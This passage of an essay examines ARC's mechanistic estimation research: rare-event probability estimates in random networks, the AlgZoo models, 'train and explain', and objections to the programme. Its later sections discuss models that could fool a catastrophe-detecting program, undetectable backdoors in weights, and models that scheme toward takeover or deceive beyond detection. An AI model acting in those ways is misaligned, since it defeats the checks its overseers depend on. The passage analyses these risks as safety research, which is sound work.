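The results on rare events matter more for compliance. In networks with four hidden layers, the researchers replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 only when its input is above 3. They gave their method about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples. That many samples would almost certainly miss an event that happens once in 570,000 runs, so sampling would estimate its probability as zero. For events that rare, the mechanistic estimate had a typical relative error below 30 per cent. It remained more accurate than the alternatives until the probability was close to one in 57 million.

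Depth is still a problem even for random networks. In 2026 ARC opened a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes planned, to estimate the average outputs of random networks with eight hidden layers. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that its own methods break down as depth grows. (Contestants may use sampling if it works better.)

### Trained networks

A random network has no behaviour worth regulating, so the method is useful only if it extends to trained ones. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the task to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would update the explanation after each training step, but ARC hasn't worked out how to do this. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that keeps only the low-order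 ones would miss them.

The best evidence on trained networks comes from ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny models with 8 to 1,408 weights. The most closely studied models take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

For sequences of two numbers, a network with 10 weights makes about one error in 13,000. The researchers explained that the network's decision depends on the sign of a function that is linear within each of six wedges of the plane. In four of the wedges, the signs and sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ should be equal but differ by about one part in 2¹¹. It therefore fails only in a thin sliver next to the line x₀ = x₁, and the size of that sliver gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the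 error rate as well. The explanation has about 40 bits of surprise, which ARC thinks is plausibly as much as training put into the network.

This approach checks the wedges one by one, and their number grows exponentially with depth. For sequences of three numbers and a network with 32 weights, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched sampling.

For sequences of ten numbers, the network has 432 weights and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. The researchers found neurons that track the largest number so far while ignoring one position, which is a sensible way to find the second largest. They could describe 5 of the 16 neurons this way, but most of the others have too many strong connections, and small errors in the descriptions build up. They did not turn their partial understanding into an estimate of the network's accuracy that could compete with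 sampling. ARC says such an estimate would be a major breakthrough. OpenAI's larger open model has about 270 million times as many weights as this network.

The position was much the same in mid-2026. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) announced that he was coming back to lead the organisation, and he told a commenter that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. The commenter replied that a private tool had already calculated the 432-weight network's exact accuracy as 0.953019, identical to the sampled figure. This match is a reason to doubt the claim, because a sampled accuracy nearly always differs slightly from the exact one. Both numbers probably come from the same samples.

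Researchers have made some theoretical progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. But Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into advice for an estimator. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, calls the problem of trained networks "remarkably hard".

### What the estimate lacks

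A new fact can overturn a mechanistic estimate, but not a valid proof. For example, if two of the three one-in-a-million conditions turned out to always occur together, the estimate would rise from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻¹². ARC hopes to search for structure so thoroughly that later surprises are unlikely, but it has no test for when a search has been thorough enough.

Like the accuracy bounds from compact proofs, the estimate describes an average and doesn't bound the error on any single input. On a finite domain, a precise enough average would rule out violations, because one violation among N equally likely prompts makes the failure rate at least 1/N. OpenAI's vocabulary allows about 10⁵³ ten-token prompts, so ruling out violations among them this way would require a guaranteed error below 10⁻⁵³.

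ARC's result on random networks limits the squared error only on average over all the weights that might have been drawn. An unlucky or maliciously chosen set of weights could have a much larger error, and none of ARC's theorems limits the error for a particular network.

The explanation π can also mislead ARC's estimator, which doesn't have to check it, unlike the verifier in a compact proof. ARC argues that some useful facts can't be checked briefly. For instance, a training process might try many sets of weights and keep an extremely unlucky one. Someone who watched the process could report this, but the estimator would have to accept the report without checking it. ARC would rely instead on evidence that the procedure for producing explanations is accurate on average over training runs.

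### What the estimate gains

In exchange for these weaknesses, the estimator can treat the unexplained parts of a network as noise. A compact proof has to cover the worst case for structureless error, whereas a heuristic argument relies on the small deviations mostly canceling, unless someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit in a vision network, in which one curve-detecting neuron activates a later one. To prove anything about the later neuron, one would have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal. Interpretability researchers normally assume that no such neuron exists unless they find one, and in a heuristic argument, that assumption is explicit.

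Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic estimate of accuracy for the transformers that pick the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof by Gross and colleagues but approximates the errors instead of bounding them, and its figures are much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proof's are. The comparison is a little unfair to the proof, because a lower bound can't exceed the true accuracy, while an estimate can err in either direction. Still, it suggests that much of the gap between 95.3 and 99.92 per cent came from the proof's worst-case assumptions.

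### Can anyone find the explanations?

The matching sampling principle is only the claim that a suitable explanation exists. ARC accepts that the principle is useless if nobody can find the explanation, and proposes a stronger version called "train and explain". For every training procedure, there should be an explaining procedure that takes about as long, tracks the training, and builds up the explanation as structure appears in the weights. This would roughly double the compute needed for training, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

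Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that these explanations are about as easy to find as the phenomena themselves, which he thinks is less likely than not. His main reason for hope is that mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have usually managed to explain them by hand too. That record may not carry over to patterns found by gradient descent, which selects for low loss whether or not anyone could explain the result. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

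A more technical objection comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can learn anything useful from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, no analysis of the finished network would help. Winer replies that this is why ARC wants to watch the training and record each structure as it forms. That works for a developer who observes the real training run, but not for a customer or regulator who receives only the finished weights and is therefore exposed to the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues.

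Another commenter on Christiano's post called the programme a bet on P = NP. Christiano answered that the programme might well fail, but that its success is unrelated to whether P = NP. He seems to be right, at least about "train and explain", which asks for explanations only of networks that a feasible training process has produced, not of worst-case networks.

### The probability of what?

Even a perfect estimator needs a precise description of the inputs and of the event. The theorems assume normally distributed inputs, but people's prompts follow no known formula. Winer suggests learning the distribution of prompts from samples and reserving mechanistic analysis for the model. He argues that training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, but nothing has shaped the world's prompts to deceive them. That seems reasonable for ordinary users but less convincing for attackers,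 who deliberately choose unusual prompts.

The event is harder to define. In ARC's example, a program decides what counts as a catastrophe, and a model cleverer than the program could fool it. ARC proposes detecting when an output passes the program's check for an unusual reason. Winer says nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold.

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argues that facts about a model's computation can't determine whether it served someone's intentions, because that depends on what the person meant and on what happens afterwards. Christiano's answers to other commenters partly address this. His estimator would give the probability that an investigation would find something badly wrong. It would never report that the model is trying to take over, but the probability should rise sharply when the model starts scheming.

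This would be a valuable warning, and nobody would have to define deception in terms of activations. But it would miss a deception that no investigation could uncover. To cover that case, Christiano wants to define the event by whatever causes the patterns people normally observe, so that a faked observation would not count. He says he has some ideas about why this should work, but not a complete account.
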